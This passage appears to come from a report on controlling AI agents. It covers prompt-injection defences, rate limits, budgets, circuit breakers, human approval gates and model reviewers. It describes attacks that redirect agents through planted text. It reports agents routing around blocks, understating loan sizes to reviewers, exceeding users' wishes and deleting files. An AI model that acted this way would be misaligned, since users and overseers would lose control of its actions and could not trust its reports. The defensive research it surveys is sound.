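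Ji and colleagues used a benchmark called API-Bank to measure how often SEAgent mistakes harmless tasks for attacks. It made no such mistakes on tasks that needed one or two tools, and two (5.13%) on tasks that needed three or more. In both cases, the agent consulted Wikipedia, which SEAgent treated as unfiltered outside text, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment.

The rule checks took less than a hundredth of a second on average in multi-agent tests. SEAgent's memory component, which selects relevant history from earlier exchanges, raised the average time for an API-Bank task from about two seconds to between three and six, and increased the amount of text the model processed by about a third. In longer conversations between several agents, the same component reduced the amount of text by 32% to 39%, because each agent no longer had to reread its full history.

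SEAgent's zero attack rate and low false-positive rate come from different benchmarks, so they do not show that it achieves both at once. Its rule against paths from outside text to sensitive tools resembles the simple check that halved the ordinary agent's completion rate in Costa and colleagues' test, so SEAgent might block far more legitimate work on AgentDojo than it did on API-Bank.

### Losing a restriction in translation

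All these systems can enforce a rule correctly and still allow something the user never approved. In Zhou and Zhang's example of the summary for Alice, the written policy is correct, but the mail service receives only a general permission to send mail. They express the requirement that this breaks as:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those controls allow to happen, α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The condition is that the controls allow only what the policy permits. In the example, the controls allow a message to Bob, but the policy permits only "send summary S to Alice", so the condition fails. If the controls instead block something the policy permits, the condition still holds, but the agent gets less done.

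The translation α is easy to get wrong. The Progent rule above compares the ordering tool's "total" input with $30,000, but that input may differ from the amount charged. If the tool submits an order for $29,500 and the supplier then adds $900 for delivery, the firm pays $30,400 even though the rule worked as written. Zhou and Zhang suggest that every tool carry a description of what it can read, send and change, so that software can compare these effects with the policy. The description has to stay current. If a tool starts forwarding data to another company, the firm needs to reconsider its permission even if the tool's name and inputs remain the same.

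Labels can disappear in the same way when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first agent correctly treated outside text as untrusted, but a summary of that text became part of the instructions to the next agent, whose planning model trusted it. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels.

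On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement is small in this test, but it closes a gap that an attacker could deliberately target. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the separate channels reduced usefulness, but only modestly for the strongest models.

### Agents that operate a screen

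Rules about tool calls work because a call such as "place_order" has a stable meaning. An agent that operates a screen might output "click at position 640, 380", which could open a product page, buy a laptop or delete an account, depending on what is on the screen. A rule based only on the coordinates would treat all three the same. On websites, AC4A can cover forbidden buttons and ceLLMate can check the resulting requests, but desktop programs have no common layer of requests to intercept.

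Keeping the planning model away from untrusted text is also harder for a screen-operating agent, because it normally looks at the screen before every step, and the screen is where planted text appears. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL by having the planning model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever the screen might show, typically something like closing a cookie notice if there is one. While the plan runs, a quarantined model examines the screen and answers the questions that determine which branch to follow.

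Such plans are much longer than those for ordinary tools, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

The fixed plan prevents planted text from adding new actions, but misleading content can still make the agent take the wrong branch of the plan, for instance if the quarantined model mistakes an advertisement for a cookie notice. With ordinary tools, a policy on data might catch the result. For agents that operate a screen, Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against this to be probabilistic, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to. A firm that can give its purchasing agent an ordering tool therefore has good reason not to let it order through a browser.

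## Rate limits, budgets and automatic halts

A rule that lets the purchasing agent place an order of up to $30,000 with an approved supplier also allows the hundredth such order. Permissions determine which actions an agent can take, but an action that is harmless once can become very expensive if the agent repeats it by mistake. A rate limit caps how many times this can happen before a person notices, and a budget caps how many times it can happen in total.

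### The token bucket

A common way to cap speed is the token bucket. Its tokens are units in a counter and have nothing to do with the access tokens that let an agent into an account. The designer chooses a capacity b and a refill rate r, and software outside the model does the rest:

1. Start with b tokens in the bucket.
2. When the agent proposes an action, add the tokens that have built up at rate r since the last update, and discard any above b.
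3. If the bucket holds at least one token, remove one and let the action go ahead. Otherwise refuse the action or make it wait.

The cap follows directly. At the start of any period of length T, the bucket holds at most b tokens, and it gains at most rT more during the period. Every action uses one, and the count can never fall below zero, so the number of actions N satisfies:

N ≤ b + rT

Suppose the purchasing agent has b = 5 and r = 2 an hour. In ten hours it can make at most 5 + 2 × 10 = 25 purchases. If it goes wrong at 9 a.m. with a full bucket, it can buy five things at once and then one every half hour, reaching the 25th at 7 p.m. A manager who looks at the orders every two hours would find at most nine bad ones.

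The bucket's capacity mostly determines the damage in the first few minutes, and the refill rate determines the damage over a long period. A simple counter that allows five purchases an hour and resets on the hour would let the agent make five purchases at 9:59 and five more at 10:00, whereas the token bucket would stop it after the first five.

However, the bound grows with time. Over a 30-day month, the same settings allow 1,445 purchases, so an agent that nobody checks also needs a budget.

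### What to count

A limit only works on the quantity it counts:

| Quantity limited | What the limit catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The same order placed again and again | One call that places an enormous order |
| Steps in the agent's loop | An agent going round in circles | A few very expensive steps |
| Money | Small charges that add up | Harm without a price, such as a leaked contract |
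| Computing | Model calls that grow longer with every retry | Cheap actions that do damage |
| Simultaneous sub-agents | A task that splits into hundreds of copies | One agent working slowly through the same list |
| Data sent out | Bulk copying of files | A password, which takes up only a few bytes |

A deployer can combine several limits. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends giving each agent a timeout, a memory ceiling and a cap on the text its model processes, and having parent agents pass limits down to the agents they call. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that also tracks bytes read and written, and counts each use against the agent responsible and every agent above it in the chain.

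Overspending on model usage is unusually well documented. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 21 open-source projects in which agents ran up unexpected charges. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code. Khan chose the projects partly because they had reported such problems, so the collection cannot show how common such charges are.

Khan also found that people use step limits as a substitute for spending limits, which works badly because steps vary widely in price. In a test with a cap of about half a cent, frameworks that counted only steps overshot it by up to 1,395%.

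A spending limit can fail if the software checks it too late. Some tools add up the cost after each call to the model, so they can allow one call too many. Khan's software estimates the most a call could cost before making it, and refuses the call if the remaining budget is too small. Otherwise it reserves that amount and returns whatever the call doesn't use. With a two-cent cap, five existing methods overspent in all 30 runs, while Khan's software never did. A four-line counter using the same estimates did equally well in tests with a single agent, so when the software checks the budget seems to matter more than how sophisticated it is.

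Reserving the maximum also ties up money. With Khan's default estimates, the software set aside a median of 2.5 times the actual cost of a call, and an average of 6.2 times. An agent near its limit may therefore have to stop even though it could afford another call. The estimate can also be too low for reasoning models, because the usual cap on answer length does not cover the hidden text that providers charge for.

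### Circuit breakers

A rate limit lets an agent carry on at a bounded speed, whereas a circuit breaker halts it. To build a breaker, a designer has to choose a quantity to watch, a threshold, what happens when the breaker trips, and the condition for resuming. Here are some possible settings:

| Quantity watched | Threshold | When it trips | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money committed in the past hour | $10,000 | The ordering tool refuses new orders and alerts the manager | The manager reviews the orders and resets the breaker |
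| Files deleted in the past minute | 20 | The software suspends the agent's permission to delete | An administrator checks what is missing |
| Failed requests to one supplier's site | Five in a row | The software blocks further requests to that site | After 15 minutes, one trial request succeeds |

The second of these breakers would have tripped in less than 0.05 seconds at the speed reported for the coding agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files.

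The condition for resuming deserves as much thought as the threshold. A timer works when a supplier's website has gone down, because the fault is outside the agent and may clear up by itself. If the fault is in the agent, a timer lets it resume with the fault uncorrected. A spending breaker that reset every hour would allow a faulty agent to commit $10,000 an hour all day.

Thresholds are hard to set without a record of normal activity. The office manager's order of 20 laptops costs up to $30,000, so it would trip the first breaker if the agent placed it all at once. The manager could raise the threshold for that task, but would have to remember to lower it afterwards. If a breaker trips often on ordinary work, people may start resetting it without looking.

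### Limits that several agents share

If each sub-agent has its own purchase limit, their combined purchases can still exceed what a manager wants. For example, if the manager wants one camera and two sub-agents can each buy one, the firm may get two.

Two sub-agents that share a counter can still exceed a limit if the software for both reads the counter before either updates it. Both might read that no camera has been bought, and each might then prepare an order. Programmers call this a race. *Agent libOS* therefore distinguishes a preliminary check, which confirms that enough is left but holds none of it, from a reservation, which sets the amount aside.

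Checking the limit and reserving a purchase in one indivisible step prevents the race. The first sub-agent's request reduces the remaining purchases from one to zero, so the second's fails. When Khan reproduced the race with several agents spending from one budget, an ordinary counter overspent in all 30 runs, while a counter with a lock, which makes other requests wait their turn, overspent in none.

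The agents could instead divide the budget in advance. In *Concordat* (2026), whatever a parent agent gives a sub-agent comes out of the parent's own allowance, so no two agents can spend the same dollar. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $100 could "give" a sub-agent −$50 and end up with $150. The developers fixed this in the next version, along with a fault that let agents keep running after their dollar budget had run out. Dividing a budget can also leave one sub-agent without money while another has plenty.

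A shared budget must also cover every way the agents can spend. Microsoft points out that most cost-control tools count requests by API key, the password-like code a program uses to access a service. If a job uses several keys or AI providers, these tools cannot link its requests and add them up. Microsoft's solution attaches one identifier to the whole job, including its sub-agents, and charges every request with that identifier to the same budget.

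Repeated requests need identifiers too. If the agent orders a camera, loses the connection before the confirmation arrives, and tries again, the firm may end up with two cameras. Zhou and Zhang list this risk of repeating an operation whose outcome is unknown among the difficulties of controlling agents.

The standard solution is to give each intended purchase an identifier and send it with every attempt. If the supplier's system has already processed that identifier, it returns the original confirmation instead of creating another order, and the firm's software keeps using the original reservation. The supplier has to support this, and the firm's software should assign the identifier itself. If the model generated a new one for each attempt, the supplier's system would treat each attempt as a separate order.

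### Bounded Agents and ToolFence

Two systems from 2026 build budgets into how they enforce permissions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives each session six ceilings: on how many times agents can pass work on, the total potential damage, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations of actions across different business areas, and computing costs. The ceilings can fall when one agent delegates to another but never rise, and a sub-agent inherits the amount already used.

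For potential damage, the organisation gives each resource a score from 0 to 1. An agent can reach a resource only if:

resource's score ≤ ceiling − amount already used

If the ceiling is 1 and the agents have used 0.7, they can still access a supplier list with a score of 0.1, but not a payroll database with a score of 0.5. The software updates the amount used before each action. This method partly counts harm instead of actions, although someone has to choose the scores.

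Muruaga proves that under these rules a sub-agent's reach never exceeds that of the agent above it. Limiting the combined spending of two sub-agents working in parallel still requires a shared account and software that handles their requests one at a time.

In a test with a limit of two money transfers, the software blocked the third. It also gave the expected result in all 99 of Muruaga's delegation scenarios, allowing 23 and blocking 76. These tests check the author's own code against the author's own rules, so they show that the software follows its specification but give little evidence of how well the rules would suit a real firm.

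With the full set of checks, including budgets, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points. It fell by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. Muruaga did not separately measure the budgets' effect on task completion.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) limits how many times each permission can be used. If a user asks for one $100 payment to the company BillPay, a language model drafts a permission for one payment of that amount to that recipient. The model sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. When the agent proposes the payment, ordinary software checks the details and changes the permission's one use from "free" to "held" in a single step. The use is gone if the payment goes through, and becomes free again if the bank confirms that no payment took place. If the outcome is unknown,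 the use stays held until someone finds out, so a retry cannot pay twice. Stopping an agent halfway through a payment leaves the same uncertainty about whether the payment went through.

Li and colleagues added their checks one at a time and measured how many unauthorised actions each version wrongly allowed:

| Checks in force | Wrongly allowed, AgentDojo banking | Wrongly allowed, ASB |
|---|---|---|
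| Permitted tool | 89.29% | 89.05% |
| Also the source of important values | 84.52% | 79.60% |
| Also the stage of the task | 45.24% | 39.80% |
| Also the number of uses | 5.95% | 0.00% |

Every version allowed all the legitimate actions in the test. The last drop is so large partly because the researchers added cases in which an agent reused a spent permission, which is what a limit on uses prevents. The result shows that the limit works as designed, but it doesn't show how often real attacks rely on repetition. All five remaining unauthorised actions came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. A limit of one payment doesn't help in that case, because the first payment goes to the attacker.

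The full ToolFence system reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero for the model Qwen3-max, while completion of tasks without attacks fell by only two percentage points. It did less well on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, where 29.4% of attacks still succeeded. According to Li and colleagues, attackers there could make a harmful action look necessary for the task, and the model that reviews new permissions sometimes approved it.

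### The precedent from securities trading

Stock markets had to deal with fast, faulty software long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The old code on that server was meant to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order. Seven years earlier, engineers had moved the function that counted the shares, so the old code no longer stopped when an order was filled, and nobody had tested it since the move. The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

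Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring program relied on people to notice a problem, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. They grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic halt at $2 million could have tripped almost at once.

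Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

The US market access rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) already applied to Knight. It requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The controls must also be reasonably designed to reject apparent duplicates and orders of the wrong price or size, whether singly or over a short period. With narrow exceptions, they must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The equivalent controls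 for an agent are a budget that the software checks before each action, a rate limit, protection against repeated requests, and an enforcement point that the agent cannot change.

Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The case is good evidence that an automatic limit works better than a number displayed on a screen, but it does not show how much the rule has reduced losses since.

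The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires investment firms to have an emergency stop that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. The chapter containing this rule, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, also requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, calls an effective kill function essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly. A kill function cannot reverse completed trades, so its benefit at Knight would have depended on how early someone used it.

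The comparison with agents fails in several ways. A broker can add up its exposure in dollars, but there is no common unit for a purchase, a deleted file and a tactless email to a supplier. A broker's orders also reach the market through known connections, while an agent with a browser can act in almost any number of places. Some of an agent's mistakes, such as leaking a document, can't be undone, whereas Knight could sell its unwanted shares, though at a very poor price.

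Knight's faulty software also did not try to get around obstacles. An AI agent often looks for another way when a request fails, as the models did when they used an administrator's tool after an ordinary one returned an error. An agent that has reached its limit on orders might email the supplier and ask for the goods directly.

### What caps block and what they miss

A cap blocks every action beyond the limit, whether the action is a mistake or what the user wanted. A payroll agent with b = 5 and r = 2 an hour would take more than eight days to make 400 payments at the end of the month. An agent that reads 1,000 suppliers' pages at a minute a page finishes in 20 minutes with 50 sub-agents, but needs more than three hours if it is limited to five.

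Setting separate limits for different actions or times makes a cap less likely to block legitimate work. ToolFence, for example, does not limit the number of times an agent can read data, and a firm could raise the payroll limit for one scheduled hour each month. However, each exception creates a period or route in which the cap gives less protection. An attacker may also exploit the budget by planting text that makes the agent repeat steps until it has used up its allowance and cannot finish the job.

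Counting actions can also miss harm. Twenty separate laptop orders use 20 tokens, but one order for 20 laptops uses only one. The firm can instead require a token for every $1,000 spent. This works well for purchases, but there is no sensible number of tokens to require for sending a customer list to the wrong person. A patient attacker can also stay below a rate limit by copying one file a day.

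A rate limit may not prevent irreversible harm, because the harm may take only one action. Even the smallest useful token bucket allows one action, which is enough to delete the only copy of a file or wire $30,000 to a thief. Slowing the agent down helps only if the harm requires repeated actions or if someone can intervene in time. The firm needs to check any unrecoverable payment, including the first, before it leaves the account.

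## Human approval before an action

An approval gate can stop even the first bad payment, but its protection depends on what the prompt shows the person and how carefully they read it. People have done poorly at careful reading when measured, so much recent work tries to ask them less often or to replace them with a model.

### How a gate works

Suppose the purchasing agent proposes an order for 12 laptops from Acme at $17,400. The enforcement point holds the request and the agent pauses. The software shows the manager the supplier, the laptop model, the quantity, the price and the delivery address. If the manager refuses, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its call and can try something else. If the manager agrees, the software sends the stored request.

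The approval should cover only that request. To ensure this, the software can store a fingerprint with the approval, a short code calculated from every detail of the request, and calculate it again just before the order goes out. If the agent has since changed the quantity to 20, the fingerprints differ and the software asks for approval again. The software also marks the approval as used, so the agent cannot place the same order twice. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that binds each approval to the proposal the person saw and records the evidence for an action before the action takes effect.

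The approval prompt should show the operation itself, because the agent's description of it may be wrong. In one test of Janus, an agent handled loan requests subject to a size limit, and a simulated reviewer approved everything. A fixed check refused every loan the agent declared to be over the limit, but four oversized loans in one setting and three in another were still paid because the agent's declaration understated the request. A person who read only the declaration could not have noticed. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, add that attackers may try to manipulate what the prompt displays, and suggest showing where each piece of data came from.

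An accurate approval prompt can still be hard to judge. If a command deletes every file matching a pattern, for example, the reader has to work out which files match. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people also care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened. A useful deletion prompt would therefore list the files and state whether a backup exists.

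### When the agent asks

A designer also has to decide which actions reach the person. There are four common arrangements, and many products combine them:

| Arrangement | What the manager does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | Approves each search, email and order | Dozens of prompts, nearly all harmless |
| Plan | Approves a list of steps once: compare three suppliers, ask for a discount, order 20 laptops | A supplier's reply can make the plan obsolete |
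| Exception | Approves only what the software flags, such as a new supplier or an order above $5,000 | Nobody looks at what the software fails to flag |
| Standing rules | Sets "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action in advance | A rule may not fit a later case |

Plan approval lets the manager judge the steps together. In the earlier example of stolen code, a plan listing all three routine steps might have looked suspicious. The approval loses its value if the agent can then depart from the plan, so the software has to check later actions against the plan and request approval again when they differ.

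Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they could not set any permissions, and the agent freely opened Gmail.

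The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each tool. Under "Needs approval", Claude once created an email draft without asking, and the browser's logs showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. Users could turn off this hidden review only by removing the tool. A setting called "Needs approval" that sometimes skips approval misleads users about what they control. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, did not let users withdraw access to a folder after granting it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a visible switch for automated review, off by default, but it applied to either every tool in a session or none. Michael and Roesner could observe only the products' outward behaviour, and these products change quickly.

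### How well people review

Users of Claude Code, a deployed agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence about how carefully people review prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Plans also give people more to object to, since a plan can be safe but unhelpful. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

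To measure directly how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in a test environment on somebody else's project, so a mistake would not have harmed them, and people may check commands more carefully when their own work is at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer. But a gap this large is hard to explain by the setting alone, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if repetition reduces attention.

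Researchers in other fields call this decline alert fatigue. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own checking. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) collects some of the evidence. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the events the aid failed to flag, while people without the aid missed 3%. *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code, found that approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points with use, while reviewers' comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The second result is ambiguous because reviewers who learn that an agent writes good code have some reason to approve more of it.

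People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action beforehand to watching and intervening, which works only for actions that are slow or reversible. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, includes the caveat that manual approval was then the default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

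### Rules that users write for themselves

If people tire of approval prompts, they might make better decisions by setting permissions in advance, while they are paying attention. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, including inbox tasks and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's goals, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

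One group approved every action. A second group decided on only the ten actions a model flagged. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model flags actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
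| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the action came up, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Overly broad categories explain only part of this. Every private-information action in the study was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything people had requested, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never".

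Before the task, participants also said whether they would want the assistant to take particular actions. They later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions to which they had answered "never". All three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved everything remained statistically reliable. The study also does not show why rule-writers approved more. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel the matter was already under control, but they also saw a different selection of prompts. No real money or data was at stake. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them.

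In the group with a model reviewer, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, and people still approved 46% of them. Better detection could not have lowered that rate, because the model missed none of the actions. Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach, for example, and nearly everyone allowed it. A person who knowingly agrees to an unrequested but useful action is exercising control, even if the approval counts as a failure in the study.

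Another approach is to learn a person's rules from their decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions about sharing data with tools. For each question, people could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always. A quarter of the questions included data that the task did not need, and every question carried a warning that this might happen.

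Only 3% of participants shared no unnecessary data, and nobody made the right choice for every item. When people mistakenly thought unnecessary data was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time. They were more careful with obviously sensitive items, withholding their social security numbers in about 46% of cases, sometimes when the task needed them. They shared vague but harmless-looking items, such as a workspace name, far more freely.

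Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict each person's choices from that person's earlier answers and the answers of similar people. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% for its high-confidence predictions. Its accuracy was 66.9% without the person's history, and a history of one to four requests raised that by 10.8 percentage points. These results suggest that an assistant could answer many routine questions for people after a little training.

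However, the model is meant to predict what people choose to share, and people overshare. An assistant that predicted their choices perfectly would overshare too, without giving them another chance to notice. Some errors are also worse than others, since wrongly refusing to share a calendar causes a delay, while wrongly sharing a passport scan may be impossible to undo. The prediction model is therefore better suited to low-risk data than to payments or identity documents.

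*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a different system from the loan-checking Janus, is a test bed for comparing such designs. The researchers ran six permission assistants through three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user, and some of the simulated behaviour was meant to resemble fatigue. User input could substantially improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding, but no design was best in every scenario. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan notes that a rule that suited the first case did not always fit the next. Simulated users make it easy to repeat a test with many designs, but they cannot show how quickly real people tire, because researchers must program the fatigue in.

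### Planning around the gate

Software can also plan its actions so that fewer of them need approval. Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, builds on Fides, which blocks an action when untrusted text may have influenced it. Prudentia gives the planning model the data labels and the rules so that the model can look for a route that avoids the block. It requests human approval only when an action still fails the check.

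Prudentia also lets the agent ask the user to approve data instead of individual actions. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without asking first, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the user has to answer ten prompts. If the user first endorses the email as trustworthy, one prompt covers all ten actions.

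To measure the benefit, Kolluri and colleagues count the actions in each run that fail the check and would need a person's approval. They call the total over all successfully completed tasks the human-in-the-loop load. A second measure is the share of tasks completed with at most k approvals:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with no more than k approvals) / (all tasks)

If an agent attempts four tasks, completes three with 0, 1 and 4 approvals, and fails the fourth, its load is 5. Its TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@4 is 75%.

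These measures correct an unfair comparison in earlier research. Studies of defences such as Fides typically counted only the tasks that the protected agent finished alone, then compared them with an unprotected agent that could take any action without asking. A careful firm would make the unprotected agent ask before every consequential action. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an unprotected agent that had to ask completed 24.3% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 59.1% for Prudentia. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia's load was 19.2 approvals and that of Fides was 36.8, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

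On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that browse websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, depending on the model and website. The users' tasks were simple, either posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

Two assumptions limit these results. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people who see an approval prompt will stop an attack, which the tester study makes doubtful. They also count an action as safe to run without approval if it passes the check for prompt injection. If a purchasing agent misread "12" as "120" in the manager's own request, the order would pass that check because no untrusted text was involved, but a manager approving every order might catch the mistake. Kolluri and colleagues say their method can replace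 approval only for security purposes.

A user who endorses the to-do email after a glance may miss an eleventh, planted item, and the agent can then act on that item without another prompt. One endorsement may be better than ten careless approvals, but only if the user checks the email carefully.

### Reusing an approval

A simpler method keeps the ordinary gate but lets one approval cover similar requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents Conleash, which reuses a decision only within stated limits on the tool and its inputs. If the manager approves a $1,450 laptop from Acme, the software might offer to allow any order for a single Acme laptop up to $1,500. A later order for $1,480 would then pass without a prompt, while one for $1,600 or from another seller would need approval again. Because the approval now covers more than one exact operation, the conditions must replace the fingerprint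 in restricting what the agent can do. They must also limit the number of uses, or the agent could keep buying laptops without further approval.

In the Conleash user study, 16 participants each tried it and a comparison interface on tasks that included requests going beyond an earlier approval. A sample of this size is enough to find design problems but too small to establish how much protection Conleash gives. Yan's results offer some indirect support for the idea, since narrower rules might make people more willing to commit in advance. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals for one recipient and propose a rule for that recipient only. Another suggestion from Yan is a short countdown for reversible actions, which would proceed unless the user cancelled in time.

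### Models as reviewers

The most ambitious way to ask people for fewer approvals is to have a model approve actions instead. Anthropic calls this auto mode. It made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system for reviewing an agent's actions. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. A classifier model decides whether to allow or block every other action, including shell commands and web requests. Its quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders only the actions flagged by the first. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software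 prompts the user.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad decision and keeps text planted in a web page from reaching the classifier. It also hides useful information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes cancelling job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

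In Anthropic's tests, the second pass reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions allowed. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request about a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

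Auto mode caught more dangerous commands than human testers did. It blocked 89% of those in the tester study, including 800 that the testers approved, and let through only six that the testers caught. Its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, improvements to the classifier reduced its miss rate on deliberately designed attacks from 12% to 7%.

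Other evidence for auto mode is weaker than it looks. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, found that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the reviewer, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so this test is weak evidence of what the reviewer added.

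An agent that decides permission requests itself may do worse than a separate reviewer. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how phone-operating agents respond to permission pop-ups. The agents often granted permissions the task did not need. A structured instruction to deny anything not strictly necessary almost eliminated these grants, but the agents then also granted far fewer of the permissions they did need.

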